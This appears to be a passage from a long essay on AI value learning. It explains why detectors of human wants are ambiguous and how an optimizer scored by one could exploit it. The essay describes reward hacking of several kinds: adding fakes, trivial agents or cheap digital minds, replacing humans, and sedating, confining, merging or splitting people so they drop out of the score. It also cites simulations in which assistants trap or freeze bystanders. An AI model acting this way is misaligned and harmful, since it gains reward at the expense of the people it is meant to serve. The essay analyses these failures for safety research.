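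Oesterheld accepts that these probabilities are ultimately subjective. He also leaves open how to compare different agents' utilities, since $u$ and $2u$ express the same preferences but $2u$ counts twice as much in the sum. The sum may be infinite or depend on the order of its terms, and nobody can compute it even for a simulated automaton. He worries that "trivial agents with trivial preferences" might dominate the sum, and notes that this is hard to check without computing it.

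### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

Practical methods for inferring wants mostly go by the name of inverse reinforcement learning. They look for a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, under which the observed behaviour makes sense. Even a perfectly rational agent leaves some ambiguity. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour in a given environment can never distinguish a reward function $r$ from

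$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation, $\beta$ the discount for delay and $\Phi$ any bounded function of the situation. Over time the added terms cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting point, so the agent behaves identically. This is harmless while the environment stays as it is. But the last term depends on how the world responds to actions, so the two functions can recommend different things once an optimizer has rebuilt the world.

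People's mistakes create a deeper ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both from it.

Take a chess player, Dan, who keeps losing. He may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Suppose he can choose between moves that give him a 70%, 40% or 10% chance of winning. A common model of imperfect choice is

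$$P(\text{move}) \propto e^{k g w},$$

where $w$ is the chance of winning after the move and $g$ is 1 if Dan wants to win and −1 if he wants to lose. The number $k$ is his skill. At zero he moves at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably he picks moves that serve his goal. A negative $k$ describes somebody who reliably picks moves that defeat it, perhaps because he has misunderstood the rules. With $g = -1$ and $k = 5$, Dan picks the worst move 79% of the time and the best one 4% of the time. With $g = 1$ and $k = -5$, he does exactly the same. Only the product of the two numbers affects his moves, so a million more games would not help.

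Assuming that bad players blunder more or less at random would rule out a negative $k$ and imply that a man who loses even to beginners is probably doing it on purpose. This assumption about how people fail is sensible, but the games can't confirm it. Asking Dan doesn't settle the matter either, because his answer is more behaviour that the planner has to account for.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the given behaviour whatever the goal. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't help. Building on an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, they add that whatever an AI then does, its shortfall under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

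Scientists often meet this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity favours the wrong answers. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. These three pairs are all about as short as any pair can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces their behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
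- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly anti-rational.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish the correct pair of goal and planner from the pair with both reversed, as in Dan's case, because the two descriptions differ only by a couple of minus signs.

The argument has two weaker points. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that writes the correct pair as a single symbol, so the result holds only for languages that are reasonable in a sense defined in the paper. The paper's claim that the correct pair is more complex than the bad ones is also only a conjecture. The evidence for it includes an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of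 every such bias. The conjecture seems plausible, but the mirror image is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false.

Two accounts of a person's wants can predict the same behaviour forever, but an AI that maximizes one may do the opposite of an AI that maximizes the other. Rival theories in physics that make the same predictions do not pose this problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers the theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour one theory over the other, but an engineer could use either for the same calculations.

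In the discussion of *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, someone proposes assuming that human values are simple and that people are quite good at fulfilling them. The reply is that this yields the wrong values, because simplicity favours the conclusion that people have no preferences at all. Yet people can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn by observation, and they suggest building a minimal set of these into the AI.

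*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know or can label what the person wants, and learning from it how wants show up in behaviour. With enough games by players who were certainly trying to win, a computer could learn what bad chess looks like when the player wants to win. This is probably the best approach for people, but it is much less promising for an octopus, since somebody would first have to know what octopuses want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that when the assumed model of decision-making is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, which need not be the agent's. A wants detector could therefore give a precise but wrong answer about the octopus, with no sign of the error.

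### Finding a person's goals inside an AI's model of the world

An advanced AI will presumably have a detailed internal model of the world, including the people in it. Some researchers on an alignment forum proposed looking for a person's goals there, so that the detector could draw on everything the AI knows about psychology and neuroscience and on what the person would do in situations that never arise. They simplified the task to one person, the operator. The procedure searches the computations in the world model, uses a classifier to pick out those that look like the operator, and gives each utility function $U$ a probability:

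$$P(U) \propto 2^{\,g(U) - K(U)}.$$

Here $g(U)$ is Kosoy's score, in bits, for how intelligently the computation pursues $U$, and $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest description of $U$. One bit of competence therefore offsets one bit of complexity, though the researchers expected to adjust this balance by experiment.

The formula avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. If only one random player in 1,024 would lose as reliably as Dan, he scores ten bits for the goal of losing and about zero for the goal of winning. The two goals are about equally simple, so the formula favours losing by a factor of about a thousand. It would be right if somebody had bribed Dan, but wrong if he had learned the rules from a bad book. The researchers argue that irrational behaviour will lower the competence score without distorting the inferred goal.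 That is true of random slips but not of consistent mistakes like Dan's, which look exactly like competence at pursuing a different goal.

The researchers say they don't know how to go through every computation in a world model, because a large neural network isn't divided into labelled programs. One reader asked whether a very advanced AI might stop representing the operator as an agent. The researchers replied that the score measures only whether a computation achieves goals, so it shouldn't depend on how the AI represents people. But the procedure still has to find some part of the model that corresponds to the operator.

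### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

In the five-essay series *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner objects to the idea that a person has one true set of values for such a search to find. A brain is a physical system, and anyone who extracts values from it has to choose how to model it. Two models of a reluctant addict can agree on every observable fact, even though one represents him as wanting heroin and the other as wanting to be rid of it. Steiner thinks both models can be acceptable.

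Attributing a preference to someone may still help to predict their behaviour. Steiner calls a preference competent if it helps in this way across a wide range of situations. But competent preferences can conflict, as when somebody wants both bacon and a slim figure, and predictive success doesn't determine which should take priority. Steiner therefore wants the AI to model people as they want to be modelled. It would learn which of their impulses they endorse and how they want conflicts between those impulses settled, then adjust its method of inferring preferences accordingly.

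The difficulty is that people's opinions about how an AI should model them are themselves preferences, which the AI has to infer with some model it already has. Steiner accepts this circularity, but where the process ends may depend on where it starts. When a reader asked whether he had formalized it, he said that doing so at this stage would leave in parameters that hide the hard problems, such as a measure of how much a model resembles an agent. His closing essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, lists several open questions:

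- How can an AI find agent-like models of people within a much larger model of the world?
- How can it compare preferences that belong to different pictures of the world?
- How should people's opinions about their own preferences change the procedure?
- How simple can the AI's starting point be if it is still to learn that humans are the ones it should learn about?

Steiner's argument may prove less than he wants. It shows that values are hard to infer, because the answer depends on the choice of model, but some models may still be better than others for reasons that don't depend on anyone's opinion. His proposal also works best for beings who have views about how others should interpret them. A newborn baby or a turtle has no such views, so somebody else would have to choose the model.

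### Momentary, considered and unimpaired wants

Even a perfect model of a person would not settle which of their wants should count. A smoker who is delirious after an operation may want a cigarette at that moment, even though he weighed his desires against each other before the operation and concluded that he would prefer to quit. Without the delirium and the addiction, he might not think about cigarettes at all and might mainly want to go home.

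Momentary desires are the easiest to detect because they directly affect what the agent does. Considered preferences appear mostly in what people say and plan. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes Armstrong's attempt to build considered preferences from small comparisons of the form "A is better than B", each tied to how the person pictured the situation. The AI sorts these comparisons by level, placing preferences about preferences above preferences about things such as cigarettes. It then combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level, until it has one utility function.

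The wants a person would have if unimpaired may never affect their behaviour while the impairment lasts. The contributor who asked for a detector wanted it to report these wants, and they matter most for the paralysed person, who cannot act on any others. But someone has to decide what counts as an impairment. In the discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a reader considers a man who drinks coffee only because he can't wake up without it, and who would prefer to drink less. An AI that treats his coffee drinking as a mistake seems to understand him. But the same reasoning could lead an AI to treat his avoidance of heroin as a mistake, because he would behave as though he wanted heroin once he had tried it.

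It also matters when an agent's preferences are measured. In an essay on preference utilitarianism, niplav (2023) argues that every stable preference implies a preference for its own continuation. An AI that served only existing preferences would therefore have to stabilize them, although most people want room to change their minds. niplav doubts that this will matter much for humans, whose preferences are probably too inconsistent, but it might matter for simpler organisms.

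### Why an optimizer gains from the cheapest reading

When a detector can't settle what Dan wants, an AI rewarded by it can exploit the ambiguity. Suppose Dan really wants to win, the detector uses the formula that rewards competence, and his mixed results don't settle whether he wants to win or lose. The AI could coach him for several years until he won regularly, and the detector would then report that he wants to win and is good at it. Or it could give him a book of plausible openings that lose. He would soon lose reliably, even to beginners, and the detector would report that he wants to lose and is good at it. Both plans lead to nearly the same score, but the book takes only an afternoon, so an AI with other uses for its time would choose the book. Dan could still want to win throughout. An AI that changed what he wants would be a separate danger.

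A detector with fixed probabilities for each reading is also vulnerable. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, far above that of a meal that all ten models rate at 9. An AI that maximized the average would look for meals like the first, which a cook would never serve. Capping every rating at 10 would prevent this error, but the AI would still favour whichever readings it could satisfy with the least effort.

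As niplav points out, unless one assumes some irrationality, one can say that every human is perfectly fulfilling their own preferences at every moment. On that reading, Dan wants to lose, the smoker wants his cigarette and the paralysed person wants to lie still, so an AI that adopted it would get the maximum score by leaving everyone as they are. No observation counts against this reading, so the designers would have to rule it out by assumption.

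## Creating entities that trigger the detector

Reading convenient wants into the people who already exist raises the score only so far. Adding new terms to the sum has no such limit, as with the thousand trivial devices in the example of Ann, Ben and Cora. What the optimizer adds could be any of these:

- Fakes, which are not agents at all. A fake might be a sculpture of a smiling person, or a pattern of electric charge that looks like nothing to a human but that the detector reports as a blissful agent.
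- Trivial agents, which do pursue a goal but have almost nothing else to them. An example is a program of a few lines that keeps a number in its own memory above five.
- Cheap patients, whose interests matter but cost almost nothing to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that engineers could give a digital mind, meaning one that runs on a computer, the preference that at least fourteen stars exist.

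A perfect agency detector would exclude only fake agents. It would still count the short program, which really does pursue its goal. A perfect detector of moral patients would also exclude the program, assuming that it isn't a patient, but would still count the mind that wants fourteen stars. Giving simple agents less weight helps only if the weight falls faster than the resources needed to run them. A program with a millionth of a person's weight that needs a billionth of the resources still provides a thousand times as much weight for the same resources.

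### The premises of the argument

An optimizer has a reason to build such things if four premises hold:

1. The score adds up over the detected agents.
2. Agents that come into existence after the AI starts work count too.
3. Some entity that triggers the detector costs less per point of score than a person does.
4. The optimizer can find that entity and build it.

If all four are true, the AI would get more reward by using the resources that go to people for something else. It would eventually want the land and energy that people live on, even without hostility towards them.

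Designers could reject the first premise by averaging over everyone. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed this in a 2006 email, *Re: Two draft papers*, so that an AI would gain nothing just by increasing the number of people. He also wanted the AI to count the dead as maximally unhappy, which would remove any motive to kill unhappy people. This works if Ann, Ben and Cora are the only people in the world, because Cora's death would lower the average from 0.27 to 0. But the AI would still gain by adding beings who are better off than the average. Once the thousand satisfied devices were included, Cora's death would lower the average by less than 0.001. Hibbard also wanted to give unhappiness extra weight, but even with a tenfold weight, her death would lower the average by less than 0.01.

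If the score were the satisfaction of the worst-off detected being, the optimizer would get no reward for creating anyone. But, as with Heitzig and Potham's formula, it would be rewarded for making the detector miss people.

The second premise fails if the designers count only agents who exist when the AI starts, though this leaves out everybody born later.

Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to accept the third premise even if the detector requires a mind as rich as a human one. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare from a given amount of resources, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds do. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if some threshold happened to lie near the human scale. Even then, human brains would be an inefficient design, because large parts of them process detailed vision, and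 blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else and to have the same moral status. This argument seems right, and the premise would probably fail only for a detector so narrow that nothing but an ordinary human could trigger it. Such a detector would miss the animals and digital minds that made people want a detector instead of a list.

The fourth premise is easy to grant for trivial agents, since any programmer can write one. It is also plausible for moral patients that take few resources to create, if digital minds are possible. It is disputed for fakes, because the optimizer has to find things that a good detector gets wrong.

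### Smiling faces

In 2001 Hibbard proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. This amounts to using a learned classifier, a detector trained on labelled examples, as a wants detector.

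The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the proposal in a 2006 draft book chapter, asking whether such an AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they describe an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. In the emails, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of turning an absurd failure of intelligence in one component into an argument about friendliness.

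Yudkowsky answered that "the AI *is* the code", rather than something that looks over the classifier's code and can return it if it does the wrong thing. The AI can know that a smiley isn't a person. That knowledge helps it predict what the classifier will reward, but doesn't give it a reason to want a different reward.

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, separated two abilities that he thought Hibbard had run together. Telling a smiley from a face is easy, because the two images differ. Sorting new images into smiles and non-smiles as the designers would is much harder, because nothing in an image marks it as an example of what they had in mind. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and

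$$2^{2^{65{,}536}}$$

ways of sorting them into two groups. Training examples rule out only some of these, and the learning method's built-in leanings determine which of the rest the machine adopts. Suppose it trains on human smiles, frowns, cats and boats. A rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits those examples exactly as well as a rule that doesn't. Yudkowsky adds that the AI also never saw "a tiny little agent with a happiness counter set to a googolplex", which would be a trivial agent, or a fake if the counter had no effect on anything.

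Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks, and it classified 100 new photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. All the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source for the story and that it may not be true.

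Hibbard's best reply is that the AI would keep learning what a human is. By 2006 he had given up the fixed classifier and wanted to reward the AI with people's agreement when it classified correctly. He pointed out that people understand one another because they broadly agree on classifications, and they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley isn't a human. An AI rewarded for matching that consensus would learn it.

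Yudkowsky has two answers to this. The first is that agreement becomes the new proxy, so the AI would mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. The second is that people stop agreeing when cases are unfamiliar. Terri Schiavo was an American woman on life support with severe brain damage, and people disagreed bitterly about whether switching it off would be murder. Even if we had photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece, they could not have settled the question, because nobody then was in her condition.

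Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face. The smiley was a poor example because it is the kind of fake that designers would think of, label as a non-smile and add to the training data. But designers can label only the fakes they think of, and an optimizer can search for others. Yudkowsky also argues that a classifier would still fail even if it matched Hibbard's judgement on every facial expression. An AI rewarded by it would seem to work while it was weak and could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was strong enough, it would take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. The classifier would detect these smiles perfectly, but they would no longer indicate happiness.

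In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded a different mistake: the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called the smiley argument moot.

### Images that fool classifiers

Later experiments tested whether a simple search can find fakes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, studied two image classifiers that were close to the best of their time. One read handwritten digits and was wrong on 0.94% of test images. The other had learned from 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, such as starfish and baseballs. The search worked like natural selection:

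1. For each category, keep the image that has received the network's highest confidence so far.
2. Pick one of the kept images, change it at random and show it to the network.
3. If the network's confidence in any category beats the record, keep the new image as that category's champion. Then return to step 2.

The researchers tried two ways of changing an image. One altered pixels independently, and the other altered a small program that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. Visitors to a website had already used the second method to breed pictures that both people and the network could recognize, and the researchers hoped that their search would do the same, but it mostly produced abstract patterns and static.

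| Classifier | What the search altered | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The last figure is close to the network's confidence in real photographs. The pixel search did badly on the photograph classifier overall, but for 45 categories it still found images that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence.

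Many of the patterns had some features of the object they were classified as. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network trained to tell categories apart learns the features that separate them rather than what a whole starfish looks like. In many images, removing repeated elements slightly lowered the network's confidence, so the extra copies had been raising it. By analogy, a fake agent would need only the features that separated agents from other things in the training data. If self-correcting movement was one of them, a lot of it might make up for the lack of everything else.

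Labelling the fooling images as fakes and retraining did not protect the digit classifier. After fifteen rounds, when fakes made up a quarter of its training images, the search still found new fooling images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked much better for the photograph classifier, whose median confidence in fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the website into the new category for fakes. These pictures did belong there, since the pattern method had generated them too, but this shows that the network had learned to recognize the method, whether or not a picture showed anything. An agency detector that learned to reject whatever looks artificial could resist fakes in the same way and miss every digital mind.

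The researchers also averaged the confidence of three different networks. The search still found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

These networks are now old, but the effect persists in newer ones. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes how to search for images that fool CLIP, a model that rates how well pictures match captions. *SPOOF* (2025) repeats the original experiment on modern classifiers and finds that they still misclassify fooling images with high confidence. ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design now common in AI, was the easiest to fool and took far fewer attempts than older kinds of network. Retraining on the fooling images made the classifiers only partly resistant, and the search could still fool them with slightly more attempts.

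The experiments support the fourth premise for learned classifiers, since random changes and a record of the best results were enough to find fakes. They are weaker evidence about a detector for the physical world, because the original networks had to divide their confidence among known categories, with no "none of these" option, and because an optimizer would have to build physical fakes instead of setting pixel values. The experiments also don't address trivial agents or patients that take few resources to create, since the optimizer can use those without the detector making a mistake.

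### Cheap patients and the replacement argument

If the detector is right about everything, whether the AI has failed depends on population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how many beings there should be and how well off they should be.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human, and they think engineers could make digital minds of this kind in several ways. Software copies quickly and exactly, so a few digital minds could soon outnumber humanity, and anyone who wanted to count for more in a total of well-being might copy themselves. Digital minds don't need housing or medicine. They could also think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than people, and so experience far more in a year. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy that sustains one person for a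 month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life.

One objection is that satisfying a desire for fourteen stars doesn't make a life go well. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, or include only preferences that the being endorses on reflection. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could meet these conditions. A digital mind could want love, knowledge and achievement, endorse wanting them and find them all in a virtual world. It would need more resources than a mind that wants only fourteen stars, but probably still far fewer than a human.

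The replacement argument starts from this difference in the resources each mind needs. Suppose the resources that keep Ann at 0.5 could keep ten digital minds at 1. Replacing her with them raises the total from 0.8 to 10.3 and the average from 0.27 to 0.86. Doing the same to Ben and Cora brings the total to 30 and the average to 1, and leaves no people. Every step is therefore an improvement on both the total view, on which more well-being is always better, and the average view. Giving extra importance to the worse off doesn't block the argument either, because each newcomer is better off than the person it replaces.

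In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar argument against utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose, so that a utilitarian would apparently have to feed everyone to them. In the schematic score, satisfaction $s_i$ stops at 1, so it can't make a single being a utility monster on its own, but a huge weight $w_i$ could. Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-patient for a being whose moral status exceeds a human's, though some philosophers deny that any could exist.

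The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse a single being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so together. The distinction matters in ethics because somebody could deny that any mind's interests count for more than Ann's and still worry about being outvoted by a trillion minds with equal claims. But an optimizer gains as much from one being worth a trillion points as from a trillion beings worth one point each, if both take the same resources to create.

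Prior-existence views reject the replacement argument because they count only beings who exist already or will exist whatever the AI does. On these views, replacing Ann is wrong because it harms her and benefits nobody who counts. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom point out that under a strict version, nobody would have a moral reason to limit climate damage for future generations, because climate policies affect which people are born. Most people would reject that, which leaves milder versions that give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

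Even a strict version protects people only until the digital minds exist. If the AI or somebody else has already made a trillion of them, they count like anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian would then have to give the digital minds everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

Non-utilitarians face this problem too. Suppose a government pays every citizen the same basic income and digital minds qualify. As they multiply, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead shares out benefits equally, the money goes where living is cheapest, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day could keep a digital mind alive for a year. To avoid both outcomes, the government must either favour humans over beings with equal moral status or restrict how digital minds reproduce.

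On the total view, an AI that filled the universe with contented digital minds would not have failed, and declining to create them might itself be a catastrophe. Supporters of the total view and of a prior-existence view could agree on every output of the detectors and still disagree about whether the AI should build the minds, so more accurate detection would not settle their disagreement.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, since even a ten-thousandth of the wealth that digital minds could produce would far exceed what humanity has today. An optimizer scored by the plain sum would not adopt this compromise, because giving super-beneficiaries 100%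 scores higher. The designers would have to add the human share as a separate rule.

People who welcome patients that need few resources should also worry about how an optimizer would choose them. It would look for the being that needs the fewest resources and still counts as a patient. Such a being is likely to lie near the boundary between patients and trivial agents, where philosophers disagree most and a detector is hardest to check. If the AI replaced humanity with minds on the trivial side of that boundary, the result on the total view would be the loss of everyone.

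## Hiding or reshaping real patients

An AI can raise its score by filling the world with satisfied devices or minds that need few resources, which adds favourable terms to the sum. It can also remove unfavourable terms. One way is to kill unhappy people, which designers can guard against, as Hibbard did, by counting the dead as maximally unhappy. But the AI could also leave a person alive and make the detector overlook them.

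### When missing someone raises the score

Suppose Ann and Ben each have 0.9 of what they want and Cora has 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares four ways of turning these numbers into a score. The total shortfall is the sum of everyone's distance from 1, so the AI tries to make it small.

| Score | Cora at 0.2 | Cora unregistered | Cora helped up to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
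| Worst-off person | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total shortfall | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

If the AI is scored on the average, losing Cora raises its score exactly as much as bringing her up to the level of the others, so it would do whichever was easier. The same is true if it is scored on the worst-off person. If it is scored on the total shortfall, losing her raises its score more than helping her to 0.9, because even someone at 0.9 has a few unmet wants. The AI would then gain by losing anyone who is less than perfectly satisfied.

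Under the plain total, losing Cora reduces the AI's reward by 0.2. The AI might still abandon her if the resources she uses could support several digital minds, as in the replacement argument. It wouldn't need to hide her, since neglecting her openly would reduce the reward no further. Hiding her becomes useful to the AI when neglect is penalized, for example because misery counts as a negative number or because the designers have added a rule that no detected patient may fall below 0.2. Such a rule protects only the people the detector registers, so it gives the AI a reason to keep the detector from registering Cora.

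The detector might also have missed Cora by accident from the start. Correcting the mistake would lower the average from 0.9 to 0.67, so the AI would have a reason to stop anyone from discovering it.

### Weakening a being until it no longer registers

Most definitions of agency depend on what a system does or brings about. An AI could therefore push Cora below the detector's threshold by sedating, confining or confusing her. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, even clumsiness can cost a being most of its weight. Cora would still want what she wanted before. (Changing her wants while she stays registered is a separate failure.)

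Doctors already have trouble detecting cognitive motor dissociation, in which someone with a severe brain injury may understand speech but be unable to move in response. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reported on 353 adults at six centres. Trained staff tested at the bedside whether each patient followed spoken commands. Within a week of that test, researchers gave the patient commands such as "imagine playing tennis" while recording brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, with EEG, which picks up electrical signals at the scalp, or with both. Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, the brain recordings showed 60 (25%) following them.

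Some of those 60 had already shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of the 140 patients whom the bedside test classed as unconscious, 28 (20%) followed commands in the recordings. A later article, *Can she hear me?*, puts the share of such patients at up to one in four.

The recordings missed people too. Of 112 patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) also did so in the recordings. One likely reason is that imagining an action for several minutes takes more concentration than obeying a single instruction. The centres also set strict cut-offs to avoid false positives. The true share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands may therefore be higher than 25%, although the sample wasn't random and the rate ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

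Two careful kinds of test missed many of these patients even though nobody was trying to hide them. An AI that gained from such errors could look for the kind of impairment that a detector handles worst.

Simulations suggest that an AI may weaken people whom it isn't scored on even if nothing rewards it for hiding them. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, ran experiments closely related to the ones with an assistant, a user and a bystander in small grid worlds. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, in some worlds after fetching a key. They can share the square, so they aren't competing. The researchers first trained both of them alongside an assistant that moved at random. They then fixed the pair's behaviour and trained the assistant, which couldn't see anyone's goal, to increase the user's influence or choices. They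 tried four measures of this:

- an estimate of the user's empowerment;
- how widely the user's final positions vary;
- the number of situations the user can reach;
- how evenly the user's possible final situations are spread.

They tested all four in each of four worlds, and the bystander lost influence every time. In one world, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway, trapping the bystander behind it, and left it there even though stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so more often as training went on. A frozen bystander has zero bits of empowerment, so a detector that recognized agents by their influence would lose track of it. This could make someone the detector missed at first even harder to detect.

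The researchers then moved the key and the goals to make 110 versions of the hallway world. With the empowerment objective, the bystander lost influence in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal in the hallway kept the assistant from pushing the box across. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective again helped the bystander but left the user worse off, though in the original layout both still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues warn that this remedy may not work with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each one can take. They also designed the layouts by hand, and the effect requires a bottleneck such as the hallway. The result shows that such harm can happen without a conflict of interest, but not how often it would happen in a hospital or a city.

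An AI may also weaken the people it does serve. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI which only tries to satisfy people's stated intentions will tend to simplify those intentions, since simple ones are easier to satisfy. They define a person's agency at time $t$ as

$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t}),$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is a goal open to the person and $f$ is its value for long-term well-being, including how able the person is to achieve it.

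Their simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. Random pushes change the value the person places on each option, and all four remain in use over 10,000 choices. They then add an AI that recommends whichever option it predicts the person will value most, and each recommendation nudges that option's value upwards. Each nudge is only 1/200 the size of a random push, but one option comes to dominate because the nudges add up while the random pushes mostly cancel out. Ten thousand random pushes typically shift a value by about as much as a hundred pushes in the same direction, while ten thousand nudges in the same direction shift it by as much as fifty.

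The simulation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Mitelut and colleagues built in the assumption that recommending an option raises its value. It does show that a tiny, steady influence can be enough. A person who always picks the same option would also be harder to distinguish from a device, because "it always picks the third option" describes the behavior about as briefly as any goal would.

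A fixed limit on how far the AI could shift any value kept all four options in use, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial. Their more general remedy is to have the AI maximize people's future agency as well as their stated intentions, with a penalty for closing off a goal. To keep a large gain in one goal from justifying the complete loss of another, they multiply the new value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor. As printed, this doesn't work for a complete loss, because the new value is zero and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. Subtracting a multiple of the loss would fix this. The remedy also covers everyone the AI's actions might affect, so it needs a complete list of those people, and a patient the detector missed would not be on it.

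### Moving the boundaries between agents

A detector can register every part of Cora and still fail to identify her as an individual if it draws the boundary around her in the wrong place. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, notes that the ethical stakes depend on how many subjects a system contains as well as on whether it can be conscious.

An AI could exploit this by getting the detector to count two patients as one. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm treats two systems with exactly the same utility as a single agent. Suppose Ann and Cora run a business together, and the AI arranges for Ann to make every decision. The detector might now report one agent, the partnership, whose wants are Ann's. The average would then cover only the partnership and Ben, so it would be 0.9 and leave out Cora's 0.2.

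Designers could not simply forbid mergers, since some are probably real. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* suggests that a person may be something like a merger of their cells, with more agency than any one cell and a concern for the well-being of them all. The partnership differs because it ignores what Cora wants, but someone would have to examine her separately to find that out.

Splitting can hide a being as well. The AI could spread a digital mind from one computer across a hundred, each doing too little to count as an agent. It could also raise the average by splitting someone who is doing well, so that the detector counts them more than once. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson asks whether a computer that simulates a brain three times and takes a majority vote, purely to guard against errors, creates three consciousnesses. If Ann were such a simulation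 and the detector counted her three times, the average would rise from 0.67 to 0.76. With a thousand copies it would be almost 0.9, and the detector would still register Cora, but she would hardly affect the average.

### Minds in a form the detector cannot read

Suppose Ann wants a stranger to add 5 and 8 without learning either number. She adds a secret 70 to the first and a secret 40 to the second, and hands over 75 and 48. The stranger returns 123, and Ann subtracts 110 to get 13. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this idea to any computation. The computer works on encrypted data throughout and produces an encrypted answer, so an observer without the key sees only meaningless strings.

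Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Somebody runs a simulation of your brain under this kind of encryption and hides the only key in another galaxy. Does the computer, which seems to be shuffling gibberish, produce your consciousness?

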